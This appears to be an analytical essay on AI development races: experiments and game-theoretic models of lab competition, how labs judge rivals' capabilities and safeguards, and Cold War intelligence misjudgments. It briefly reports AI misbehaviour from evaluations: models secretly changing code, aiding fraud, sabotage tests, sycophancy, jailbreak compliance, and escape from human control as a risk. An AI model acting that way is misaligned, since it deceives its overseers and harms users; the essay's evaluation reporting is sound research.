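The models assume that labs calculate their best strategy and follow it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted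 at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

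The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The data supported none of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. People in this group behaved differently, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they chose Unsafe more or less often.

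The findings relevant to racing came from exploratory analyses run after these null results. Participants tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice. In the fullest regression, when the players were roughly level and the participant had just played Safe, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the participant's odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the preregistered mixed-effects analysis, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

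The data are consistent with the idea that fear of falling behind makes people reckless, but they don't establish it, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for each participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In the same regression, participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

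The experiment can't settle whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous, because Fernández Domingos and Han didn't vary what the players knew. Every participant could see the opponent's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress throughout. Testing disclosure would require hiding some of this from half the pairs and comparing the results. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas a disaster caused by an AI lab would harm many other people. Even the copying effect is only an association, because each round's choices depended on everything that had happened before.

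The results suggest that people take into account a competitor's visible behaviour as well as the size of the risk. This is some reason to expect a report of a rival's carelessness to influence a lab, but the evidence is weak because a company has lawyers, a board and months to decide.

### Why rivals distrust a warning

Sometimes a lab wants its competitors to know something so that all of them will slow down. Suppose Anthropic finds signs that models of a certain size deceive their developers. It could warn OpenAI, which is training a similar model. But OpenAI knows that Anthropic would also benefit commercially if OpenAI stopped.

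*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, models a race between two labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting danger and decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In one result, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap, the labs are so afraid of losing their position that they set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling evidence then fails to meet the threshold, and the labs do not coordinate on safety.

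The other result is that if a lab selectively discloses only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, its rival learns to discount whatever it shares. A simple calculation, not from the paper, illustrates why. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A test for it gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the labs agreed beforehand on a single test and it came back alarming, OpenAI should raise its estimate to 67%. But if Anthropic might have run ten independent tests and shown only the worst, an alarming result is almost certain when the danger is real and 65% likely when it isn't. OpenAI should then raise its estimate only to about 28%, even if Anthropic actually ran just one test.

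The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. A likely reason is that a lab gains little by exaggerating if its rival can run the same test in a few weeks. A rival that is a year behind has no comparable model to test, so it may have to rely on the lab's word for a long time and might reasonably suspect that the warning is a trick to keep it behind.

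This weakens the case that a wide gap makes a race safe. A leader with a one-year lead has time to be careful, but others will find its warnings hard to check. Labs three months apart can soon check each other's warnings, but they have more reason to rush. A leader could partly solve this problem by letting rivals test its internal model, as the proposal for internal model transparency would require, or by agreeing on tests in advance. Either would bring rivals closer to verifying the evidence before they catch up.

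### A wide gap

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take every precaution once its lead reaches e. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of when to deploy a dangerous AI, in which uncertainty about how close a rival is pushes labs to deploy early. If reliable monitoring confirms that the rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader has an effective monopoly and puts safety first. This supports giving the leader information about its rival's position, but it offers less evidence on whether the laggard should have such information too.

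The laggard's reaction depends partly on enmity. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies before learning to make them safer, a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high. If the American and Chinese governments each see the other's success as a catastrophe, a wide gap between their countries is therefore less reassuring than the same gap between two American companies.

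Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. also treat capability as fixed. In their models, a lab that learns it is twelve months behind can respond only by cutting its precautions. A real lab could also buy more chips, hire its rival's researchers or try to steal its model. Opponents of publication worry about these responses as well as about weaker precautions. The models leave them out, so they probably understate the danger of disclosing a wide gap.

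### A narrow gap

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's position is most dangerous when the gap is narrow, because the leader can take almost no precautions without losing its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same when capability largely decides the winner, but much less danger when luck matters. Both models assume that the leader responds only to competition, but a narrow gap would also free Anthropic from its duty to delay, whether or not the company published its estimate.

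Publishing that two labs are close might persuade them to negotiate, or to ask a government to impose the same delay on both, because they would know that neither can stop safely alone. These models omit this possible benefit. *Racing to Ruin* allows for a joint stop, but only if the labs trust each other enough.

### A rival's good safeguards

None of these models includes a third party that announces labs' safeguards. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a lab that knows both labs' capabilities can work out how careful its rival will be, so news about safeguards would add nothing. A real lab can't work this out, so the news would matter.

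Under the same payoffs, if the rival's safety is fixed at 0.7, a lab that is 0.1 ahead can choose any safety level below 0.8 and still win. If the lab believed the rival's safety was 0.3, it would think it had to stay below 0.4 to win. So learning that a competitor is careful lets a leading lab be more careful too.

A lab that is 0.1 behind, by contrast, gains more by overtaking its careful rival. With e = 0.5, letting the rival win is worth 0.35 to the lab, while overtaking it with a safety just under 0.6 is worth almost 0.6. The lab will therefore overtake, so the winner will be less safe than the original leader would have been. Karnofsky expected some of Anthropic's competitors to respond to a pause in this way.

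The effect of disclosing a rival's safeguards depends largely on whether they slow the rival down. Months of extra testing do, and announcing them lets competitors know how much time they have to catch up. A good misuse filter that is already running may barely delay its owner, so disclosing it gives competitors less reason to rush and something they can copy. Anthropic's general upleveling commitment might even require Anthropic to try to copy it. Disclosing this kind of safeguard seems the least likely of the four to make a race more dangerous.

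### A rival's poor safeguards

In the same calculation, a leading lab that knows its rival is careless has to be careless too if it wants to win. If the rival's safety is 0.3, a lab that is 0.1 ahead has to keep its own safety just under 0.4. The leading lab also has less reason to let the rival win, because a reckless winner is likely to cause a disaster. The copying that Fernández Domingos and Han found also suggests that one competitor's carelessness encourages another's, though their players reacted to choices they saw for themselves and not to a competitor's report. OpenAI's clause about rivals without comparable safeguards allows a similar response.

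The models leave out the effect of disclosure on the careless lab. In all of them, a lab chooses its level of safety by considering only the race and the risk of disaster. An actual company whose filters turn out to be weak may also lose customers, face questions from regulators or hear complaints from its own staff, and it can often fix a filter in weeks. No experiment has yet tested whether that pressure outweighs the temptation for other labs to lower their standards.

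## How accurately a lab can judge a rival

A lab that accuses a competitor of weak safeguards needs to judge them correctly, but it has little direct evidence. In its October 2025 brief, GovAI examined this problem for labs that relax their own safeguards because a rival's are weaker. GovAI divided that decision into three judgments and identified a likely error in each.

### Three judgments before relaxing a safeguard

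A lab must decide whether the rival's model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. GovAI worries that the lab will overestimate the model and use the estimate to justify weaker safeguards. The lab may rely on the rival's press releases and published test results, which can exaggerate the model's performance or report tests that aren't comparable. Even a model's own developer can be unsure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

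The lab must also decide whether the rival's safeguards are equivalent to its own, and it is likely to underestimate them. Companies keep some measures secret for competitive or security reasons, and others, such as steps taken before release, may not be evident from a model's answers. Two companies can also get the same protection from different techniques, so a lab that looks only for its own technique may wrongly conclude that its rival has nothing comparable.

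According to GovAI, labs seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The traffic carried an "internal use" flag, according to thezvi, so a rival testing Claude as an ordinary customer would have learned nothing about the gap. But a skilled outsider can sometimes find weaknesses that the lab itself misses. thezvi concludes from the August Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around the company's filters.

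Finally, the lab must judge whether relaxing its own safeguards would raise total risk. OpenAI's framework rules out a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's older policy used the word "small", but neither company gave a number. Small increases can add up. If six labs in turn each raise total risk by 10%, it ends up 77% higher, even though each lab thought its own contribution was minor.

Relaxing a safeguard is justified only if the lab gets all three judgments right. If each judgment has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the lab gets all three right only 51% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because commercial pressure affects all of them. GovAI also warns that labs may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. If a lab overrates a rival's model, underrates the rival's filters and plays down its own added risk, the mistakes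 won't cancel out, because they all favour relaxing the safeguard.

### When misuse risk would really stay the same

The argument that "attackers could just use the other model" depends on three conditions. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using both. GovAI considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

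Suppose a rival's unfiltered model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.0% if every would-be attacker used it, and that the added risk is proportional to the number who do. If a fifth of them know only a more famous lab's filtered model, the chance is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82%. If the famous lab then drops its filters, those attackers get help too, and the chance rises by 0.18 percentage points to 1.0%. An analysis that ignored what attackers know would have put the famous lab's marginal risk at zero. Attackers who combined the two models might push the total above 1.0%.

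The argument is weaker still for accidents, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. If a careless company has 10 million users and a competitor with 90 million adopts the same standard, ten times as many people are exposed. The argument is also weak for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and GovAI points out that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

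### What a competitor can see

Most of the evidence available to a lab concerns what its rivals have already finished.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | The least a rival can do | Filters can conceal abilities, and the rival may have a stronger model in internal use |
| System cards, the documents that labs publish with new models | Test results and safeguards | The rival chooses the tests and what to leave out |
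| Independent tests | Scores that allow comparison across labs | They mostly cover released models |
| Hiring | Where a rival is investing | New staff may take months to produce anything, or work on something unexpected |
| Computing capacity | The largest model a rival could train | Outsiders rarely know how much of it serves customers |

Even if a lab knows the total size of a rival's data centres, it may not know whether a fifth or a half of the chips are available for training. Its estimate of the rival's largest possible training run would then be uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

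Good safeguards can make a model's capabilities harder for a rival to judge. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. It released a more restricted version, Fable 5, which passes cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when its filters detect them. A competitor that tested Fable 5's hacking skills would therefore have measured skills close to those of Opus 4.8, which scores far below Mythos 5. The competitor could have avoided this mistake by reading the system card, but only because Anthropic had described the arrangement there.

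A lab sometimes learns more about a rival when the rival discloses information by accident. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reviewed a draft blog post about Claude Mythos that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released. Competitors learned this twelve days before Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview.

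A lab usually cannot see a rival's internal models, unpublished safeguards or plans. It can ask customers, suppliers or new recruits about them, but it may not be able to tell a well-informed answer from a rumour.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which its staff were already using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The day before, a competitor would reasonably have taken Mythos 5 to be Anthropic's strongest model. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. Other labs probably have similar models.

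How far the competitor would have underestimated Anthropic depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on the internal test of diagnosing past technical problems, Model 2 scored more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to the level that Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff.

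The two measures can rank models differently. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the research test, more than Mythos 5, although Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. thezvi suspects that the general index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't give it the broad skills a commercial product needs. The research test is closer to what Anthropic's policy on competitors is about, but no competitor can run it.

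Model 2 shows that public evidence can make a rival look weaker than it is, whereas GovAI is worried about labs overstating their rivals' strength. A lab could miss a rival's internal model and still exaggerate the threat from its public ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reduced some of this uncertainty by running their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company accessed the other's models through the interface that outside developers use, and relaxed some external filters on its own models so that the other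 could complete its tests.

Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Given instructions that encouraged cooperation, these two models provided detailed help with simulated tasks such as planning a terrorist attack, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

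Both companies warned against exact comparisons, and their reports show how the test setup can distort results. Bowman and colleagues ran most of their tests with software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because of that software. Claude models also did much better in a test of secret sabotage, but the researchers attributed most of the difference to their own setup, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps. A less careful reader could have concluded that OpenAI's models were less capable.

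OpenAI had similar problems judging Claude's safeguards. In one jailbreak test, mistakes by the automated grader made Claude look weaker than o3, and the two matched once researchers allowed for those mistakes. Claude did well in another test, but that result may overrate its safeguards. OpenAI had replayed attacks that its staff developed against its own models, and Claude may have had weaknesses that those attacks weren't designed to find.

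The exercise covered models rather than complete products. ChatGPT can have extra instructions and filters that the developer interface lacks, so Anthropic's results did not show how well OpenAI protected ordinary users. Anthropic also had no access to the models' private reasoning, and it could not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not support it. GPT-5 was not available during the tests, but OpenAI had released it by the time the companies published their results on 27 August. Neither company learned from the tests what the other was training, how well it protected its model weights or when it planned its next release.

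Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising. A lab can also test rivals' released models without an exchange. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, followed 2025 tests of models from across the industry with new case studies in 2026. In their simulations, frontier models secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud. METR's pilot with four companies covered internal agents, but did not let the companies inspect one another.

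### What a two-point lead is worth

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index and another lab's best model scored 165. The top score had been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so the two-point gap equaled about seven weeks of progress.

The index's scores change slightly between editions. Epoch scored OpenAI's older o1 model at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equivalent to about ten days. If each of the two leading scores could be off by 0.4 points in either direction, the true gap would be between 1.2 and 2.8 points, or between four and ten weeks. One revision of one old model is a poor guide to the index's total error, which could easily be larger.

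Internal models matter more. The table shows how the gap changes if a lab has an unreleased model 1.5 points above its best public one, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

| Who has the stronger internal model | Real gap | Time at 14.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs or neither | 2.0 points | 7 weeks |
| Only the lab that is behind | 0.5 points | 2 weeks |
| Only the lab in front | 3.5 points | 13 weeks |

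The calculation is rough because Anthropic measured Model 2 on its own version of the index. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview a day after publication to distinguish this version from the public one.

Converting a point gap into weeks also assumes that labs improve steadily. thezvi reports that on Anthropic's index, Opus models stayed on the trend line while Mythos was several months ahead of it. A rival that is seven weeks behind could take the lead with one jump of that size, or fall much further behind if its next training run fails.

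Anthropic doesn't define "significant lead", but one sensible meaning is a lead long enough to finish the missing safeguards before the rival catches up. If the safeguards take five months, the lead would need to be about six points. Adding 1.5 points in case the rival has a better internal model, and 0.8 for revisions to both scores, brings it to about eight points, or seven months. The gap in September was a quarter of that size.

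A general index also can't show whether a competitor will soon have what Anthropic calls a highly capable model, because Anthropic's definition depends on automated research. Two labs whose models score two points apart on the index could be a year apart in how well those models do research. Anthropic would probably need a much larger gap on the public index, or direct evidence about the rival's internal work, to have "clear evidence" of a lead.

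### Why intentions are harder to judge

Anyone with access to a model can test its capabilities, but a rival's intentions are harder to judge. The rival may not have settled on a plan, because its executives disagree about what to do next or are waiting for test results. They can also change their minds quickly and without any visible sign. And one company's plans may depend on another's. If OpenAI would slow down only when it expected Anthropic to do the same, Anthropic would have to estimate what OpenAI believes about Anthropic.

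Even a known decision can have several explanations. Anthropic wrote that it did not "currently" plan to release Model 2. thezvi suggests that the model might be too specialised or too dangerous, or that Anthropic might worry about speeding up its competitors. Anthropic's own, more mundane account is that it never meant to release an exploratory model. A competitor that saw the decision as evidence of caution would expect Anthropic to handle its next model quite differently than one that saw it as routine product planning.

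Published policies help a lab judge a rival, but companies revise them. GovAI notes that Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on other organisations, then removed that statement in September. The September version still allowed the company to adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. A competitor that had read only the February version would have had an outdated idea of when Google DeepMind might relax its measures.

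Commercial sacrifices are better evidence of a lab's commitment to safety than statements. Any lab can say it takes safety seriously, but one that wants to race would be reluctant to cancel a large order for chips or keep a finished product off the market. Anthropic presumably gave up revenue when it delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview, so competitors could reasonably conclude that it was willing to lose sales over safety.

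Rivals could not conclude that Anthropic was willing to slow its research just because it had no plan to release Model 2. A lab can hold back a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, and Axios reported in August that Anthropic was not broadly slowing development. To judge whether a rival has slowed its research, a competitor would need to know whether the chips reserved for training were idle or had moved to other work. An electricity bill would not be enough, because chips that serve customers use power too.

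A lab that knows a rival's computing capacity sometimes doesn't need to judge its intentions. If the rival lacks the chips for a much larger training run and can't get them for nine months, it can't start the run before then, whatever its executives want. Once the chips are installed, the rival could start within days, and its competitors would have to judge its intentions from its statements and past behavior.

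## Past judgments of rivals that could later be checked

Outsiders can seldom compare a lab's judgment of a competitor with the competitor's own records. Historians can make this comparison for some judgments of secret weapons programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, because governments have since opened their files. The United States misjudged the German atomic bomb project and the Soviet missile force, and in each case the surviving records include the evidence, the decisions and the eventual correction.

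### The German atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, American scientists agreed that Germany was well ahead of them in the research needed for an atomic bomb. Their estimates of the lead ranged from six months to three years. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research, that he didn't see how the United States could catch up unless the Germans had missed something or military action delayed them.

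Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, uses archives to reconstruct the evidence for this belief. Much of it was about resources. Germany had seized Europe's most productive uranium mine, in Czechoslovakia, and Europe's only working heavy water plant. Heavy water can help sustain a nuclear reaction. Germany also had excellent scientists. Otto Hahn had helped discover nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg had turned down several American job offers in 1939 to return to Germany.

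The evidence about what the Germans were doing was thinner. Peter Debye, who had directed a leading physics institute in Berlin, said that he had been forced out and that practically every German who knew about atomic physics was going in and out of the building. The physicist Leo Szilard passed on a false third-hand report that the Germans already had a chain reaction going. Houghton considers each piece of evidence a reasonable cause for anxiety and writes that together they produced near-panic.

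Most of this evidence was about Germany's capabilities and revealed very little about its decisions. In June 1942, the German scientists concluded that separating uranium isotopes was too difficult in wartime, and turned to reactors for powering ships. Heisenberg later estimated that German nuclear research cost about 5 million marks in total, compared with perhaps 200 or 300 million for rockets. Two months after the Germans gave up on building a bomb, the Americans set up the Manhattan Project to build one on an industrial scale, partly out of fear of Germany.

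The Germans, by contrast, underestimated their rival. Time reported Senate testimony that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away" and had believed the Allies were even further from success than they were.

### What the Alsos mission found

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and its foreign intelligence, thought the British were probably right but wouldn't treat the question as settled until someone explained away the reports of German uranium stocks. Anthropic's lead scenario similarly requires clear evidence that rivals are far behind, although Groves, when in doubt, chose to keep building a weapon.

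Groves got his evidence from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe. Its scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, was a nuclear physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans captured him.

The decisive evidence came from Strasbourg in late November and early December 1944. The captured scientists told the team very little but had left thousands of documents, from which Goudsmit learned that the Germans had separated no significant amount of the uranium needed for a bomb. They had only recently begun work on a reactor and had not achieved the self-sustaining chain reaction that the Americans had produced almost two years earlier. He judged that they were about as far along as the Americans had been in 1940.

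Goudsmit took the findings to Bush, who then met General Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith. Smith asked whether he should press Eisenhower to attack faster and accept heavier casualties to end the war before Germany could use a bomb. Bush replied that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them. Knowing that a rival was far behind allowed the Americans to be more careful, and supporters of monitoring hope it would do the same for AI developers.

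That December, American intelligence also sent an agent, Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture was on an unrelated topic and beyond Berg's knowledge of physics. He talked to Heisenberg after dinner, correctly decided on very little evidence that the German project was no threat, and let him live.

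The correction didn't end the American programme. Goudsmit noted in a later account, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that the team had found its proof eight months before the first American bomb test. IEER's *Always the Target* cites fragmentary evidence that senior planners already assumed in May 1943 that they would use the bomb first against Japanese forces. If so, Germany's progress had begun to matter less to decisions about the bomb well before anyone measured it. The Alsos mission received more staff after Strasbourg and turned to keeping German scientists and uranium out of Soviet hands.

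American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. The consensus was that the Soviets probably could not build a bomb before 1953, but they tested one in 1949. Houghton partly blames the dismantling of much of the wartime intelligence organisation. Several agencies collected information piecemeal, and their analysts often extrapolated from the American and German projects because they knew little about the Soviet one. The successful effort against Germany had given the United States experienced people but no information about the Soviet project.

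### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. U.S. intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many the Soviets would have. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

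| Source of the figure | Date of the forecast | Soviet ICBMs in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force intelligence | Late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA | Late 1957 | 100 |
| CIA | Early 1960 | 36 by the end of the year |
| Number later found to have been deployed | | 2 by the end of the year |

The Air Force's forecast was 250 times too high. Even the CIA's year-end forecast, made after the year had begun, was 18 times too high. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

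*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a top secret estimate by the United States Intelligence Board, sets out the agencies' reasoning and draws on assessments from November 1959. The Board expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and expected 640 by mid-1963.

They disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions. Everyone accepted that Soviet industry could build the larger force. To predict what the Soviets would build, the Board calculated how many missiles they would need for various purposes and then judged which purpose they had. Most members thought the Soviets wanted a substantial deterrent and the ability to strike first if they expected an attack. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought they wanted "decisive military superiority". The Board warned that its calculations were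 especially sensitive to assumptions about how well Soviet missiles would perform and how American forces would develop.

The argument about Soviet aims distracted from a simpler possibility, that the first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that it was unwieldy, needed a massive infrastructure and was deployed at only one operational location. The Soviets were already developing two better missiles, and American analysts tended to confuse preparations for those with a wide deployment of the first. Similarly, a lab that sees a rival buying chips and hiring staff could conclude that the rival's next model is nearly ready when the rival is actually preparing for a later one.

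### Why the missile estimates were so high

One reason was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. American analysts had few sources to test the claim against, and a CIA paper that June accepted as fact that mass production had started. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" and that what mattered was Americans' belief in Soviet power.

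The forecasters had their own interests. The Air Force, which stood to gain money from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest figures. In the Board's next annual estimate, the Air Force put the Soviet force at about 200 by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy put it at about 50. Readers who allowed for the Air Force's interest would have come closer to the truth but still overestimated the Soviet force, because even the lowest of these estimates was too high, according to Bird and Bird.

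Officials also confused what the Soviets could build with what they were likely to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that its intelligence figures would now describe the probable Soviet programme rather than what was theoretically possible. Until then, people had often compared a theoretical Soviet maximum with the number of missiles the United States planned to have. A lab would make the same error if it compared the earliest date a rival might finish a model with its own realistic schedule.

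The estimates were secret, but officials leaked selected parts, so the public argued over fragments. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, preferring the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials had told Congress. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, which includes a draft talking paper from 1968, argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but "did not cause it". This is plausible, since Sputnik itself had alarmed the public. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the US government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

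### Proving that something is absent

To settle the matter, American intelligence had to show that the Soviet Union had no large missile deployments anywhere in its vast territory. U-2 spy planes had photographed the main test centres but not most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960, the first fully successful satellite of the CIA's Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

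Opinion still changed slowly. In December 1960, some agencies defended estimates of a large Soviet missile force, although satellites had already covered large areas and found little evidence of one. In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing and that very few missiles were operational. The agencies cut their estimate sharply between June and September. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961, four years after the first Soviet test.

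Anthropic would face the same difficulty in showing that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and it has no equivalent of satellite photographs to help. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A photograph can show that a field contains no launcher, but a photograph of a data centre shows only roughly how large it is, not what the models inside can do.

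Labs also have less time to correct a mistaken view of a rival. American intelligence needed more than two years to correct its view of Germany and about four to correct its view of Soviet missiles. A correction that slow would be of little use to labs whose progress is only a few months apart, and they would act on the mistaken view in the meantime. Karl Mueller makes this point about governments in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive AI capability could provoke an attack even if the capability is a fantasy.

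### What OpenAI's founders believed about Google

In a 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman suggested to Musk that if nobody could stop AI from being developed, it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, and this view was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI later that year.

In 2018, Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google unless it drastically changed its execution and resources. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to respond. This doesn't disprove Musk's claim about OpenAI's capability, because nobody can know whether OpenAI would have failed without the money. Warnings often can't be checked afterwards if they lead people to act.

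The founders also made claims about motive. In 2017, two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AI dictatorship. Later events haven't tested this worry, because DeepMind never gained enough power to show how Hassabis would use it.

### Claims about DeepSeek and copied outputs

Amodei made a claim that was easier to test. In February 2025, he said on a podcast that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. He added that he did not think DeepSeek's models were yet dangerous in this way. Anthropic did not publish the test, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly, but they could run similar tests because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights.

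The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with most overtly malicious requests, while the American models refused most of them. This supports Amodei's general claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but it doesn't confirm his ranking on Anthropic's own test. The center also judged DeepSeek's models less capable than the best American ones. Because the center is part of a government that wants American companies to win, it would be useful for independent testers to repeat its tests.

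In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee that month. The US government's 2025 evaluation measured how DeepSeek's models behaved and performed, but did not investigate whether the company had copied anyone's outputs.

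A lab that accuses rivals of training on its model's answers has unusually good evidence for part of the accusation, because the suspicious traffic passes through its own servers. Anthropic published totals for the accounts and exchanges and described the patterns it had found, but outsiders could not inspect the underlying records and had to trust Anthropic about who controlled the accounts. Even the complete records would not show how much the answers had improved the rivals' models. Measuring that would require the rivals' training data, or training comparable models with and without the copied answers.

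### Why these cases can't give an error rate

These cases are not a random sample. The missile gap is famous because the estimates were so wrong, and the OpenAI emails became public because the founders fell out. If a lab correctly judged in 2024 that a competitor was six months behind and planned accordingly, that judgment is probably still confidential.

If labs' mistaken judgments of rivals become public more often than their correct ones, outsiders can greatly underestimate the labs' accuracy. Suppose labs make 100 judgments of their rivals and get 90 right. If half of the mistakes become public but only one in twenty of the correct judgments does, outsiders will learn of five mistakes and four or five correct judgments. They might conclude that labs are wrong about half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

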